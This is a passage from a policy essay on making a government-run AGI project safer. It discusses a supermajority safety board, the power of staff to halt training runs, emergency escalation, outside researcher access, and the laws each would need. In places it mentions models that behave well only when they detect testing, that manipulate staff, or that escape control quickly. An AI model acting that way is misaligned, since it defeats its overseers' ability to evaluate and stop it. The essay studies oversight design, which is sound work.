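An exercise from RAND's *Infinite Potential* series comes closer to that decision. In its Two Moonshots scenario, participants act as American officials responding to a Chinese crash program to build AGI and to an American company that wants government support. They often favoured investment and looser energy rules, and they discussed giving AI companies access to classified data. These measures would help the companies rather than replace them. Participants also recognised that they had to judge whether the technical claims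 they were given were true. However, the threat in the scenario was China's progress, not sabotage.

Rich Girven of RAND reports that the team has run 52 two-hour exercises, each based on one of nine crisis scenarios, totaling more than 1,400 player-hours, or about 13 players per exercise. Two hours is long enough to record officials' first reactions, but too short to show whether a project they created would stay careful. With so many runs, RAND could test the link between attacks and takeovers fairly directly by giving some groups a crisis that includes sabotage and others the same crisis without it, then comparing how many groups choose state control.

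### Seven safety features

Hastings-Woodhouse starts later, after the American government has brought AGI development under its direct control, and asks how to make the project safer. The proposals draw on semi-structured interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. Hastings-Woodhouse does not say how many experts took part, who they were or where they disagreed, so readers have to judge the proposals by their reasoning and precedents and cannot treat them as a consensus.

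| Feature | What it would do | What it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Send warnings to leaders quickly and protect people who dissent | Project rules, plus new law for stronger whistleblower protection |
| Pause protocols | Let staff or the president halt training, and set conditions for restarting | Project rules, plus new law to protect staff who use them |
| Board oversight | Make risky steps depend on the approval of outside experts | An act of Congress |
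| Audit and risk monitoring | Have one team check the safety work and another estimate the chance of catastrophe | Project rules, plus new law for a special inspector general |
| Geopolitics division | Track rivals' progress and plan for crises | Existing presidential powers |
| Verification project | Develop ways to check that countries obey limits on AI | An existing national laboratory and money from Congress |
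| Automated research plan | Limit the authority of AI researchers and how far they speed up the work | Project rules, with the board's approval |

Technical teams would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever the computing power behind a model grew by a set amount, and whenever a model showed an ability on a fixed list. For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, the system that carries urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. A state project would have an advantage here, since few engineers at a private company could get a warning to the president that fast. But the most detailed public description of CRITIC dates from 1979, when any official could write a message but only the NSA could send it on. If the NSA ran the AI project,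 someone else would have to handle warnings about it.

The geopolitics division would be separate from the people building AGI, because they might exaggerate a rival's progress to justify going faster. It would prepare for a threat of war, a Chinese breakthrough, stolen weights, and a coup by people inside the project. It would also plan for an American pause. If the project paused, Hastings-Woodhouse wants the government to tell China that it has stopped, offer evidence of the danger, and seek a treaty. This would remove much of China's reason to attack. If American datacenters were already under attack, the president might still refuse to announce a pause, for fear of rewarding the attacker or revealing that the American project was in trouble.

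The limits on automated research would probably come under pressure first. Hastings-Woodhouse calculates that if AI made research 30 times faster, people might need at least 30 times as many hours to review it, and therefore wants a hard limit on the speed-up. Officials who feared a rival was about to overtake them would see that limit as the main thing holding them back. The verification project should be easier to protect. It could work outside the secret core of the AGI project, with foreign partners and less strict clearances, because it would not need access to the most powerful models.

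### A board that can refuse permission

The project would need the board's approval at several checkpoints: before a major training run, between the main training and later refinement, before staff used the model internally, and before they gave it access to more systems, data or computing power. Each time, the technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the risk was below a limit set by the board. Nuclear regulation offers a precedent, since reactor designers have to show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years.

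Passing a checkpoint would require a supermajority. Hastings-Woodhouse does not specify a fraction, but a two-thirds rule would have changed the plot of *AI 2027*, in which the committee voted 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Continuing would have required seven of the ten votes, so the committee would have had to stop. The safety case matters just as much, because it would have required Agent-4's supporters to prove that it was safe, instead of leaving OpenBrain's worried researchers to prove that it was dangerous.

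A supermajority rule is useful against ordinary disagreement, but much less so against a fear that everyone on the board shares. If each member of a ten-member board has an independent 0.5 chance of wrongly approving an unsafe model, the model gets a simple majority of at least six votes 38 percent of the time, but a supermajority of at least seven only 17 percent of the time. If an attack on the project alarms the members enough to raise each one's chance of wrongly approving the model to 0.7, it gets at least seven votes 65 percent of the time.

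Who sits on the board therefore matters a great deal. Hastings-Woodhouse wants it to be civilian-led and made up of technical experts with full votes, unlike the four physicists who only advised the Interim Committee in 1945. The closest model for appointments is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees the Energy Department's nuclear weapons plants. It has up to five members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. By law, all must be respected experts in nuclear safety, and no more than three may belong to the same party. They can demand access to the plants and a reply to their recommendations, but the department may reject their advice, whereas an AI board could refuse permission.

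It would rule only on technical safety and leave strategy to others, though Hastings-Woodhouse admits the two overlap, since fear of a competitor can affect how much risk members accept. Finding qualified members would also be harder than in nuclear safety, because researchers do not agree on what counts as expertise in catastrophic AI risk.

Even a good board might not receive an adequate safety case. Nobody yet knows how to write a full one for models much more capable than today's, and models may behave well in tests only because they recognise that they are being tested. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that following the rules strictly would probably mean long pauses. A government that felt threatened would be tempted to weaken the standard while still requiring the board's approval, and the board would then approve safety cases that were no longer good evidence of safety.

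It might also replace the members. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, another body that Hastings-Woodhouse takes as a model. Hanson said he was dismissed without cause. Congress could give the board its powers by law, but may not be able to stop a president from removing its members.

### Who may stop a training run

Some dangers could develop too quickly for a board to meet. Hastings-Woodhouse would let any member of the technical staff, however junior, halt a training run immediately. The employee would need to contact only a senior colleague on duty, who would carry out the instruction. That colleague would not interact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Within an hour, the employee would justify the halt to the project's compliance and risk teams. A credible concern would go to the board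 and a senior official within several more hours, and the board would decide whether to restart. The president could also order a halt through the same colleague.

Other industries already do this. Toyota lets anyone on its production lines pull a cord that stops the line, and airlines train junior crew to challenge their captains. Under a 1980 Supreme Court ruling, American workers can also refuse a task they reasonably believe could kill or seriously injure them, but the ruling doesn't give them a right to stop other people's work.

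A saboteur could use this power too, as Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges. The suggested alternative is to let employees only request a halt, which the compliance or risk team would have to consider quickly. Whether that is good enough depends on how fast a model could escape control. An hour's review would add little risk if escape took days, but if it took seconds, no employee could react in time and the project would need automatic shutdowns. The power to order an immediate halt matters for dangers that develop over minutes, and experts disagree about whether those are realistic.

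The risk of sabotage looks smaller once the pauses have a time limit. A spy who halted a 90-day training run for an hour every week would delay it by about 13 hours, or 0.6 percent, and would have to explain each halt to people trained to look for spies. Secretly corrupting the training data would do far more damage. In *AI 2027*, American cyberattacks slow DeepCent by about 25 percent, partly because its staff must keep checking their data for tampering. That figure is a guess, but the reasoning is sound, since fear of hidden sabotage can delay a project more than an open stoppage does.

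False alarms could still do harm if they led senior staff to ignore real ones. A halt would also be more dangerous if it switched off a model that defends the project's networks, as Agent-4 does in the story. The power to order a halt should therefore cover training runs but not security systems.

Protecting honest employees who stop a run is harder. Security officers in a project under attack would have good reason to investigate anyone who stopped a run, and they could suspend that person's clearance during the investigation. After one or two such cases, few people would use their power to stop runs. The project's leaders could promise not to punish a halt made in good faith, but Congress would have to give employees a way to enforce the promise before an independent judge. Regular drills in stopping runs would also help, because a real halt would then look less like disloyalty.

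This power alone would not have saved OpenBrain. Its researchers had weeks to make their case, and they lost because the leaders feared DeepCent. An emergency halt gives the people in charge a few hours and forces them to make a decision they will have to answer for. A long pause still depends on whether they are willing to fall behind.

### Disclosure without release of the weights

Kokotajlo would rely less on a good internal structure and more on outsiders. In the AI Futures Project essay against secret AGI, he proposes that once a developer's models reach an agreed level, it should publish its best internal scores on every important capability. It should also give at least 10,000 outside researchers closely monitored access to all the models it uses internally. The researchers could give the models questions and tasks, look for flaws and study alignment, but could not download the weights.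 The developer would also publish an up-to-date safety case, invite comments, and let employees criticise it publicly without prior approval.

He is less confident in these measures than in his argument that secrecy is dangerous, and admits that they would let bad actors learn some things sooner. The same small group would still make the final decisions, but would have to make them in front of people who understood the evidence.

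A government under threat would object most strongly to giving 10,000 researchers access to the models. If one in 1,000 were a spy, a rival could have ten people with access. Spies could use the models for hacking or collect the models' answers to train a competitor, though monitoring would limit both. The project would have to assume from the start that some users were enemies and withhold any ability too dangerous for them to have.

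A smaller group might provide much of the benefit. If each reviewer has an independent 1 percent chance of spotting a flaw, 300 reviewers will find it about 95 percent of the time. The larger group matters for very obscure flaws. If each reviewer's chance is only 0.01 percent, 300 reviewers will find the flaw about 3 percent of the time and 10,000 will find it about 63 percent. A threatened government could reasonably start with several hundred vetted outsiders, far more than the several dozen OpenBrain admits at first, and add others as it learns how to restrict dangerous uses.

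Publishing capability scores could raise or lower the chance of an attack. Arnold worries that rivals could mistake an ordinary project for a bid for superintelligence, and published scores would make that less likely. But rivals might also see a sudden jump in the scores as a reason to strike. Delaying publication would reduce this second risk but make the scores less reassuring. Publishing the safety case is easier to defend, because Kokotajlo thinks its arguments would do little to help a rival race faster. Officials could remove details of the training methods and still let outsiders check the reasoning.

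### Orders, laws and emergencies

A president could set up much of this without Congress. An executive order could create the reporting rules, the checkpoints, the risk team and the geopolitics division, and the president could declassify capability scores and safety cases. Private developers could adopt Kokotajlo's measures voluntarily, and he wants their chief executives to start by promising not to build AGI in secret. But a president can quickly revoke an executive order, and companies can drop their promises when a competitor catches up.

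Congress would have to give the board binding powers, create a special inspector general, require private developers to admit outside researchers, and protect staff who halt a run or report a danger. Letting employees speak freely, as Kokotajlo wants, would require the largest change if the state took over. Otherwise, the Espionage Act and the lifelong duty to submit writings for review would apply to anyone who cited classified results to criticise a safety case.

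Congress is unlikely to design a careful board in the weeks after an attack, so it could pass the law in advance and have it take effect automatically if the government took control of a frontier project. The nominees could then obtain clearances and practise judging safety cases while the companies were still in charge.

Such a law would probably have to let the president override the board in an emergency, since a president with no legal way to do so might ignore the law. Congress could discourage use of the override by requiring a signed explanation, an expiry date and prompt notice to the leaders of both parties. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires presidents to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities. Presidents have often disputed that law's limits on how long they can fight, but they have regularly sent the reports.
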